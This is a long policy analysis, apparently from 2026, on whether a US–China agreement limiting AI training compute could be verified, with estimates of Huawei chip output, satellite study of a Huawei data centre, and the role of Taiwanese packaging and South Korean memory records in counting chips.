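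In the model, sabotage works by raising the penalty. If a cheating country stood to lose 27 instead of 6, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, and even poor intelligence might be enough. But intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts mistaking a Chinese national cloud computing program for a bid for superintelligence. At the higher penalty, if each side catches real cheating 20 percent of the time and wrongly punishes an innocent rival 10 percent of the time, cheating costs a country 3.0 on average and complying costs 2.7. If false alarms rise to 15 percent, complying costs about 4.1, which makes cheating the better choice.

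AI Frontiers raises other problems with observation. Chips and data centers may be poor guides to progress when a new algorithm can make up for missing hardware, and a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can report it. MAIM also brings back the inequality it was supposed to avoid, because American labs are probably easier to spy on than Chinese ones. China would therefore be more likely to find and attack an American project, while the United States could miss a Chinese one.

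Other critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after an attack, whereas the loser of a race to human-level AI would have no second strike. This objection is weaker against MAIM than against ordinary deterrence, because the sabotage is supposed to happen before anyone wins, but it becomes serious if intelligence about a rival's progress arrives late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable and predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, though not stop progress permanently. It warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

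A modest agreement could make deterrence safer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adopts a rule from Cold War treaties that lets each side check compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbids interference with the other side's. This would improve detection a little without letting anyone into a fab, although *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that such methods work poorly against deliberate concealment.

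The threat of sabotage would also give an innocent country a reason to invite inspectors. If visits cut false alarms from 10 percent to 2 percent in the example, the expected loss from complying would fall from 2.7 to about 0.5. A country worried about a mistaken attack might accept losing some secrets in exchange. But inspectors would also learn where the most important chips were and how well the country protected them, and their government could use that information to plan an attack.

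## How much China could make without being counted

China could have no more undeclared chips than it can make or smuggle in, so the size of its chip industry limits the danger. Outside estimates of that size vary widely. For 2026, estimates for Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, range from about 250,000 chips to 2 million. Almost all of these estimates come from models of the supply chain, because nobody outside China has counted the chips.

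### Processors, memory and machines

SMIC probably has more than enough capacity to make the processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative, and the figures exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself.

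The number of good processors on those wafers depends on yield. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites reports of yields between 5 and 20 percent for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 80 large dies to a wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would carry 58 million dies a year, of which 2.9 million to 11.5 million would be good at Ascend yields. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so SMIC could supply 1.4 million to 5.8 million a year if it made nothing else. SMIC also makes phone processors, which are smaller and waste less silicon.

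Huawei has since made its dies smaller, probably to improve the yield, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with about 665 for the 910C, according to Epoch AI.

Memory is scarcer. China made almost no HBM in 2025. CXMT, its largest memory maker, was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of that year, and Epoch AI projects that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much. Huawei sells some of its chips with memory under its own brand, but Epoch AI assumes that the HBM comes from CXMT, XMC or smugglers.

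Huawei has so far relied mostly on foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung sold them 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei has also found a way to use less HBM. It planned to make about 750,000 of the 950PR, a version of the 950 that probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones. This memory moves data more slowly than HBM, so the chip suits the part of running a model that needs a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little data transfer. Inspectors who checked chip production against HBM deliveries would miss these chips, which are half of Huawei's output this year, so they would also have to count chips at the packaging plant.

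Lithography will limit the quality of Chinese chips for longer than it limits their number. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC makes the 950PR on its N+3 process, without EUV machines. Epoch AI calculates that N+3 fits half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. It expects SMIC's next process to increase that density by only about 20 percent, and it doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

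IFP cites an analyst who doubts that Chinese toolmakers will win a meaningful share even of the market for older immersion machines within ten years. It also notes that TSMC started 7-nanometer production only in 2018, 15 years after ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine. China will probably need less time, because a newcomer can learn from ASML's work. American Affairs (2026) is far more bullish, arguing that China is already ascendant in chipmaking equipment. Neither view changes the count for the next year or two, because memory is the tighter limit.

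### Why the estimates disagree

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his main estimate and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. The aggressive estimate may be right, since Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 in September and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. The Commerce Department's figure may be lower partly because many of these chips contained dies made by TSMC, and the department may not have counted those chips as Chinese.

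Figures for 2026 have changed even more. The table gives them in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversion rates of 0.76 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

| Source | Published | Basis | Huawei chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Chinese-made HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| IFP, from Bloomberg | October 2025 | Huawei's target for dies | 800,000 | 610,000 |
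| McGuire, main case | December 2025 | High end of public estimates | 1 million | 630,000 |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Double the main case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | All sources of memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Most of the difference between the SemiAnalysis forecast and Epoch AI's estimate comes from memory. Patel and colleagues asked how many chips Huawei could make once its foreign HBM ran out, and expected production to fall. Epoch AI added up chips from every source of memory, counting 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 80,000 950DTs (the HBM version of the 950) with smuggled HBM, and 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The last number is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast, so both estimate that Chinese HBM could support about a quarter of a million chips. The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate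 use memory that the earlier forecast left out.

The later estimate, from Epoch AI and summarized in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), is probably better. It draws on another year of evidence, and its total matches what Huawei itself expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES (2026) forecast in April that Chinese companies would ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in total, more than half of them from Huawei. Still, Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and it inferred them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

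There is little physical evidence about China's domestic production of AI chips. In October 2025, IFP noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC processors and Korean memory, so China might not yet have made these chips in volume. Huawei's 950 went into mass production early in 2026, and analysts expect most of its processors to come from SMIC. Buying a few dozen chips on the open market and taking them apart would help settle where the parts come from, but it would not show how many chips exist.

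Politics may also affect which numbers people stress. McGuire and IFP cite a low figure to argue that export controls work, while the American Enterprise Institute cites a high one to argue that the controls have gaps and should be tighter. Both sides support export controls, so their choice of numbers may reflect emphasis more than evidence.

A verifier would also need to know how much computing power China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, added up every source it could find and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 904,000 came from Chinese designers, 460,000 from legal imports, and the rest from smuggling and computing power rented abroad. A colleague who worked backward from the needs of Chinese AI models reached nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk warns that the number is reliable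 only to within an order of magnitude.

The domestic part has a narrower range, 560,000 to 1.1 million, but the gap could still fill several very large data centers. It also depends on Epoch AI's sales figures for Huawei, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. A verifier who watched only Huawei would miss about a fifth of the domestic total, which came from other companies such as Alibaba and Cambricon.

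China publishes some totals. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. The match is encouraging, but the speech left out where the chips were and who made them, and a verifier would need both to check the total.

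### What the gap between two estimates could train

IFP's range for Huawei's projected 2026 output, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, is often cited in Washington. Feith (2026) repeated it to the Senate Banking Committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*. The low end comes from SemiAnalysis and the high end from Bloomberg. IFP counts five 910Cs, or ten dies, as one B300, so Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies equals 160,000 B300-equivalents.

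Suppose Huawei's output is really at the top of this range and China declares the bottom. The undeclared chips would amount to 98,000 B300-equivalents, and a verifier relying on the two estimates could not show that the declaration was false. If all of these chips worked on one training run for 90 days at 40 percent utilization (the share of their theoretical speed that they actually achieve), a simple calculation gives:

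98,000 × 2.47 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This formula uses a B300's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. At that precision, a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. IFP instead counts a B300 as about 3.8 H100s because it uses the chip's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models. IFP's unit therefore makes Huawei's output look smaller for training than it is. IFP later estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if Blackwell chips were measured at 8 bits, or 49 times as much at 4 bits.

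Calculating from the actual chips avoids the problem. The 98,000 units represent 490,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 370,000 H100s. At the same utilization, these chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 50% more than the simple calculation gives.

Forty percent utilization may be too high for Huawei's chips. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, which is worse than its specifications imply. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. If utilization were 20 percent, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁶. But a government determined to use a secret stock of chips would presumably put its best engineers on the software, so a cautious verifier should plan for 40 percent.

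Developers rarely disclose the size of their largest training runs, but a common public estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The hidden chips could do roughly two such runs in 90 days. Today's largest runs are probably bigger, since McGuire cites growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, the largest run would reach nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, and the hidden chips might need most of a year to match it. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. On the same assumptions, it could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, about three times as many as the hidden chips.

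The spread between two forecasts is only a rough guide to what a country could hide. By the end of the year, a verifier would know more than SemiAnalysis or Bloomberg did in 2025, and could probably rule out the lowest figure. The true number may also fall outside the range. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents is about 230,000 in IFP's B300 units, well above the top of IFP's range.

### The same stock under a high cap and a halt

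Whether 370,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be dangerous depends on what the other side may lawfully do. The table compares the 90-day run with three possible caps on a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest cap, 10²⁴ operations, and the other two are invented.

| Cap on one training run | Hidden 90-day run, compared with the cap | Time the hidden chips need to reach the cap |
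|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ operations | About one-ninth | About 2 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 11 times | 8 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 1,100 times | 2 hours |

Under the highest cap, China would gain little from the hidden chips. American developers could lawfully train models with nine times as much compute, and they would have far more chips to run them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and the hidden stock would equal less than 2 percent of that output. An American government might reasonably accept that risk in exchange for limits on the largest runs.

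A cap of 10²⁴ operations would effectively halt frontier training. American companies would still own millions of chips, but inspectors would check that nobody used them for large training runs. The hidden Chinese chips would be the only large group available for training a more capable model. The United States could lose its lead without falling behind in hardware, because its own chips would be doing other work until it discovered the hidden training and restarted its own.

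Verifying a halt therefore requires a far more accurate count than verifying a high cap. Without inspectors in the factories, current estimates are not nearly accurate enough to certify a halt.

They may also become less adequate as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relied entirely on Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. A verifier who underestimated that year's production by 10 percent would miss 1.2 to 1.8 million, more than Colossus 2 has now. Analysts would have to become about ten times as accurate by 2030 to miss no more than they would with a 10 percent error in 2028.

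### What satellites showed at Horinger

Chips that China has installed may be easier to find than chips it has made. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, from the outside. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for the campus's three zones.

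Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers could draw. The campus has many near-identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably hold no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones could together support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

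Satellite images also gave clues about which buildings were running. In one, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored ghosts around them, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which dates each building's progress, also used the cars parked outside. On this evidence, one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start later this month.

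The images could not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling about four months earlier. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold difference. The range is this wide even though outsiders had already found the campus, photographed it many times and knew it belonged to Huawei.

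The chip estimate also depends on earlier estimates of Huawei's sales, so it isn't an independent check on them. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used about 11 percent of all 910Cs by August, which makes their chip estimate plausible. But if Huawei had made twice as many chips as analysts thought and put the extras elsewhere, Horinger would look the same from above.

Chinese officials supplied some of the evidence. A public ceremony marked the start of construction, a local government announced that one building had passed its completion checks, and published reports gave the share of racks in use. An undeclared site would have no such public record. Epoch AI's wider search of China's main data center hubs found only two other sites likely to match or exceed Horinger, which suggests that outsiders can find the biggest commercial campuses. The search does not show how many secret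 or smaller sites they have missed.

Uncounted chips would still be harder to hide in large numbers. If they needed as much power per unit of computing as the Horinger campus does, 370,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips would need about 780 megawatts, between four and five times what the campus now uses. A single site that large would probably attract attention, but smaller, scattered sites might not.

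### Whether a whole factory could go undeclared

An advanced chip factory is at least as conspicuous as a data center. It needs a large cleanroom, a steady supply of electricity and very pure water, and regular deliveries of specialized gases and chemicals. Thousands of people may work there, many with such rare skills that rivals would notice them leaving their old jobs. Construction takes years. Intelligence agencies would have many chances to detect a secret factory, although there is little public research on how often they would succeed.

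Chipmaking machines are easier to trace than the building that houses them. Most immersion lithography machines come from ASML, whose engineers often visit them. Patel and colleagues, at a private research firm, used equipment purchases and links between companies to trace a network of factories connected to Huawei, despite its use of shell companies. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing two years earlier. A government with access to suppliers' records and intercepted messages could presumably detect more than they did.

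It is easier to find a chip factory than to learn what it makes. Feith told senators that dozens of fabs were reportedly producing restricted chips for Huawei, and American Affairs describes a Huawei-led network of thousands of affiliated companies. Analysts disagree about which of these plants can make advanced chips and how soon. Satellite images could show a plant's size and perhaps its power use, as they did at Horinger, but a fab making phone processors looks much the same from above as one making AI chips. An undeclared production line in a known factory is therefore a more likely problem than an undetected factory.

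Making the 980,000 dies in the hidden stock would take about 5,100 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield, or less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. A government would also have little reason to build and staff a secret plant for that volume if it could use part of an existing one. If China let them in, inspectors with limited time would do better to check known factories closely than to search the country for unknown ones.

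A secret plant would need at least three immersion machines to make those dies, based on the American Enterprise Institute's figures for machine speed. China has several hundred deep ultraviolet machines of various kinds. To rule out such a plant, a verifier would have to account for nearly all of the immersion machines among them, including any that Chinese companies had resold or moved. ASML's records would make this feasible for foreign-made machines, at least while its engineers can still visit. For Chinese-made machines, a verifier would need similar records from the toolmakers, some of which belong to the same network as the factories they supply.

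## Whether American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories restore the balance

To certify that the United States had no undeclared compute, China would have to account for chips made mostly outside both countries. Taiwanese plants make most of the processors in American data centers and do nearly all the advanced packaging, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. China could therefore in principle estimate the American stock from foreign records, the method that works for an import-dependent state. But those records belong to companies in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and South Korea, and both places rely on American protection. Some of the production is also moving to the United States.

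### Where American AI chips come from

TSMC's first Arizona fab has run a 4-nanometer process at high volume since late 2024 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). By July 2026 it was making processors for Nvidia's GB300 (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). Those processors then had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method that sets processors and HBM side by side on a thin slice of silicon. Foxconn and Wistron have set up plants in Texas to build the finished chips into servers, so a processor can cross the Pacific twice before it goes into a server.

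The next table shows the progress of the other American plants. The dates come from GeekRadar; *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026); *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026); and, for the packaging company Amkor, a 2025 forecast by the trade publication I-Connect007.

| Plant | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Building complete, equipment due to start arriving in late 2026 | 3-nanometer chips in volume in the second half of 2027 |
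| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Equipment due in September 2027 | Volume production by the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No public date |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Early construction | No public date |
| Amkor packaging plant, Arizona | Under construction | Opening in 2027 or 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Trial runs possible in mid-to-late December 2026 | Commercial production in 2027 |

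Nobody publishes how many AI chips are made in Arizona. TSMC says only that its site there will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The site's first fab also makes products other than AI processors. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year for phones, tablets and watches, and AMD (2026) has tested its server CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, there.

That mixture would make it hard for an outside analyst to estimate the fab's AI chip output from its capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each wafer yields enough good dies for 21 of Nvidia's two-die chips. If Nvidia gets a tenth of the wafers, the fab makes enough dies for about 500,000 AI chips a year. If Nvidia gets half, it makes enough for about 2.5 million. An analyst who knew the fab's exact capacity but not its customers' shares could be off by about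 2 million chips a year.

Intel and Samsung make little difference to the count so far. Intel's chief executive announced in November that the company had signed the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process, but Intel has not disclosed the customer's name or how many chips it ordered, according to Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. Microsoft will use Intel's packaging for some of its own chips, but neither company has said which chip or when. Samsung's Texas plant will make processors for Tesla, including the AI5 for self-driving systems, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*. A $16.5 billion contract covers its successor, the AI6, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). Elon Musk has suggested also grouping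 such chips in training clusters, so negotiators would have to decide whether a chip designed for a car counts as an AI chip.

Memory is the part that depends most on foreign factories. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in South Korea, and the third supplier, Micron, is American but makes its HBM in Asia. TechNews' *晶圓在美、封裝在台！「美國製造」AI 晶片的骨感現實，關鍵環節仍斷鏈* (2026), a Taiwanese article on the "made in America" chip, concludes that the supply chain cannot stay inside the United States any time soon because packaging and HBM still depend heavily on Asia.

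The United States currently looks more dependent on imports of finished chips than China does. American companies design nearly all of the AI chips that American data centers use, but almost all of those chips arrive from abroad, loose or inside servers.

### What foreign records could show China

The best place to count American AI chips would be TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that every Blackwell processor made in Arizona still goes to Taiwan for packaging. Inspectors there would see those processors alongside the ones made in Taiwan, and would not need to know how Apple and Nvidia divide the wafers in Phoenix.

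Customs data would be less useful than a packaging count. Taiwan publishes its exports by category and destination, but many servers reach American data centers through assembly plants in Mexico. A server may also contain one AI chip or dozens. American companies install chips in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia as well. A packaging count would give the total, and verifiers would then have to trace the chips to their owners.

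South Korean memory records could provide a cross-check, as HBM deliveries would at an inspected Chinese plant. Each B300 uses eight HBM stacks, so anyone who diverted 50,000 B300s would also have to account for 400,000 stacks.

Private analysts already do a rough version of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* tracks the main parts of AI chips, and its methodology compares the supply of logic wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM with the number of chips sold. The comparison has to allow for delay, since companies usually sell a chip weeks or months after making its parts. Company records would be far more precise than these estimates, but inspectors would still have to match individual shipments, because one month's totals for parts made and chips sold would cover different chips.

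A count at the CoWoS plants would miss some chips. I-Connect007 points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation processor, has a simpler design and that factories could make it entirely within the United States. It is slower than a B300 and uses a different kind of memory, but many of them together could still run AI models. An agreement that defined AI chips by their packaging would not cover it.

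The larger gap will open when advanced packaging starts in Arizona. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the United States. TSMC also plans to build packaging plants. A processor could then go from wafer to finished chip without leaving Arizona. The memory would still have to come from South Korea, so China would lose the better of its two foreign counts but keep the one based on memory. Micron has said it will bring HBM packaging to the United States too. If it also made the memory there in quantity, an American company could build an AI chip without any foreign factory having a record of it. Beijing would then depend on access to American plants, just as Washington depends on access to Chinese ones.

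This will take years, and Taiwan is expanding too. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports that TSMC will add three packaging plants in southern Taiwan, next to two already in mass production. Most American AI chips should therefore still be countable abroad into the late 2020s. But a verifier looking for a hidden stock needs to find the chips missing from that count, and even a small American packaging plant could supply many of them.

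### One percent of American output

American companies supply so many more AI chips than Chinese companies that a small percentage error in counting them could hide a large stock. Feith told senators that "U.S. production" in 2026 would be about 6.89 million B300-equivalents. That figure, from IFP's October 2025 report, counts American companies' chips, which are mostly made in Taiwanese factories. One percent of it is 68,900, which is more than the report's low estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output (62,000) and a little under half of its high estimate.

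Both forecasts are more than a year old, and production on both sides is probably higher now. Epoch AI's newer estimate for Nvidia alone is about 6 million B300-equivalents, the unit IFP uses, and that excludes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. Its estimate for Huawei is about 230,000. On those figures, one percent of American output would be about a third of Huawei's. This matters mainly because China would have to count chips much more accurately than the United States would. To rule out 50,000 hidden B300-equivalents in one year's production, China would have to account for more than 99 percent of the American chips, while the United States would have to account for about 80 percent of Huawei's.

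An error of one percent, or 68,900 chips, would be easy to make. About 19,000 of American companies' chips are made each day, so this is less than four days' output. If chips take a month on average to get from the packaging plant to the data center, more than half a million are in transit at any time. Others are being repaired, or returned to the manufacturer because they failed. Discrepancies of this size would occur all the time even with honest reporting, and a government could use them to hide chips.

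On the same assumptions as for Huawei's undeclared output, 68,900 hidden B300s could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 500 times a cap of 10²⁴. China would have as much reason to fear these chips as the United States would if China had the same number.

Under a loose agreement, China might reasonably ignore errors of that size, because the hidden chips would add only one percent to what the United States could lawfully use. The same number of hidden chips in China would add a much larger percentage to its lawful total.

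An agreement that set the same ceiling for both countries would make verification unequal again. If each could operate 500,000 B300-equivalents, the United States would have to destroy millions of chips or put them into sealed storage, and a one percent error would leave tens of thousands unaccounted for. China might have few chips to give up. Equal limits would therefore be harder to verify in the United States, even though it is easier to observe, because it has more chips to count.

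### American openness as a substitute for inspection

Chinese analysts can follow American factories through company filings, permits and the press, often within days. At the groundbreaking in Phoenix on December 4, President Trump put TSMC's investment at $365 billion. TSMC corrected him through Reuters, and GeekRadar reported the next day that the total was still $265 billion. In July, a Samsung engineer announced on LinkedIn that the design of Tesla's AI5 chip was finished and that the Texas plant would make it. He deleted the post, but only after journalists had reported it.

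This kind of information mostly shows where the factories are and when they will open. It reveals much less about how many chips they will make. Intel's chief executive said in November that the yield of 18A was "now at 70%," which is far more than SMIC has ever disclosed about its own processes, but he did not say how Intel measured it. The yield could be much lower for large AI chips than for small laptop processors made on the same line, and even with a precise yield, calculating total output also requires the number of wafers.

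Financial accounts are too coarse as well. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, and Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* put the second quarter of 2026 at about $39.6 billion. If TSMC receives $2,000 for the silicon and packaging in each B300, 68,900 of them would bring in about $138 million, or less than a thousandth of a year's revenue at that rate. No analyst could find that amount in the accounts, even if TSMC reported honestly.

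Company records might also be legally incomplete, because the Securities Exchange Act allows the head of a federal agency to excuse a company in writing from its duty to keep accurate books when national security is involved. The United States has kept large industrial projects secret before. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988, although thousands of people must have known about it. Intelligence agencies already use classified data centers that American cloud companies built for them. A secret American project would probably not need a secret fab, because it could buy ordinary Nvidia chips, which Taiwan would have counted correctly, and send them to a building that Chinese inspectors could not enter.

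People are probably a better source than documents. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development, according to IFP. If an American company broke an agreement on AI, many of its employees would be supporters of the agreement, and they could tell a reporter. China has no obvious equivalent. Even so, a government could staff a classified project with vetted people who would face prison for talking.

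American openness therefore raises the chance that China would eventually learn of a violation, perhaps enough to deter one. It helps less with certification, because a Chinese official who had read every filing and permit still could not rule out the missing one percent. The official would also have to trust that the openness would last, since a government planning to cheat could start by classifying more.

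The United States could add to public information by sharing its own chip count. The chip registry that IFP proposes would give Chinese inspectors a list to sample from if it included domestic customers. IFP also wants an industry consortium to coordinate building a "fully verifiable data center." Both sides could test the equipment there, but this would provide no information about chips kept elsewhere.

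### Taiwan as a place to count

Washington routinely works around the obstacles posed by Taiwan's legal position. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, few countries recognize it as a state, and Beijing objects to treating it as one. The two sides signed their January 2026 trade and investment deal under the auspices of the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). These two organizations serve as unofficial embassies.

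Nuclear inspection in Taiwan is a closer precedent. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when its government still held China's seat at the United Nations. In 1971 the seat passed to Beijing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expelled Taiwan's representatives, but inspections continued under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan later accepted the more intrusive measures the IAEA introduced in the 1990s. The agency reports its findings under the heading "Taiwan, China." When Beijing joined the treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's signature illegal and void, but it has let the inspections continue.

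So Taiwan can accept international inspectors for decades without anyone settling its political status. But inspections alone did not stop the secret nuclear weapons program Taiwan ran in the 1970s and 1980s. The program ended only after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor, and could do so because Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and nuclear fuel.

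Nuclear inspectors verify that Taiwan is not building a weapon, a check that Beijing and Washington both want. Under a similar arrangement for chips, inspectors would use the commercial records of Taiwan's most valuable company to check on the United States, for the benefit of a Chinese government that threatens to take the island by force. American leverage over Taipei, which made the nuclear arrangement credible to everyone, would be Beijing's main reason to doubt the results of chip inspections.

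Taiwan could gain from taking part. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because they believe the world's dependence on it discourages a Chinese attack and gives the United States a reason to help. Moving production to Arizona may weaken that shield. If a US–China agreement relied on counts from Taiwanese packaging plants, both powers would have a new reason to keep those plants running undisturbed. Taiwan would also gain a practical role in an agreement that the two powers would otherwise negotiate without consulting it.

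The losses could be larger. Packaging records show who is buying what and in which quantities, information that customers such as Nvidia and AMD pay TSMC to keep confidential. The records would also help Beijing work out which buildings matter most, which has an obvious military use. Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a crime to pass core chip technology to China. Only counting finished chips might not break that law, but inspectors who watched the production line would probably need an exemption, which Taiwanese legislators would be reluctant to approve.

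Taiwan could find the agreement's rules harder to accept than the visits. If the draft treaty's halt on unmonitored production covered Taiwan, Beijing could use its veto to keep TSMC's AI production lines idle, and Taiwan would have no vote. Any government in Taipei would find that hard to accept and would want at least a guarantee that its factories could keep working during a dispute. Such a guarantee would remove the halt that gives the draft its force.

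### South Korea and the memory count

South Korea has none of Taiwan's difficulties over status. It is a UN member with embassies in Washington and Beijing, and it could sign an agreement in its own name. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, also have sales records that both sides want. Their records of HBM sold for American AI chips would help China. Their records of sales to Chinese customers for the stockpile of about 13 million stacks, enough for some 1.6 million chips with eight stacks each, could help Washington narrow one of the more uncertain parts of China's baseline.

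That makes South Korea a natural place for an exchange. It could give the same kind of records to both governments at once, so neither would have to go first. The records would not cover HBM that smugglers move after the sale or that Chinese companies make themselves, but each side would receive data it could not easily collect alone.

Seoul would have to weigh this against the interests of two of its largest companies. HBM is their most sought-after product, and SK Hynix has a multi-year deal to supply Nvidia with the newest version. A tight limit on AI chips would cut those sales sharply. Records that revealed yields or prices would help Micron, and help China's CXMT even more. South Korea would probably insist on releasing only totals, or only whether two totals match.

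Both companies also own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which stores files, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes it in Dalian and makes ordinary working memory in Wuxi. These plants need American permission to bring in new equipment, and at the end of 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission with annual approvals. They also need China's permission to operate. In 2017, after the South Korean company Lotte gave up land for an American missile-defense system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of its stores. If the South Korean government reported a finding that embarrassed either country, it would worry that China might shut down Korean businesses or that the United States might withhold the next equipment approval.

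SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes ordinary memory dies, and in principle it could also make some of the dies for HBM. Under an agreement that monitored memory, inspectors would have to check that it was not doing so for Chinese customers. SK Hynix has good reason to cooperate, since it would lose its American licenses if it were caught supplying such dies to them. The plant's production records would also give Washington an unusually clear view of one factory in China.

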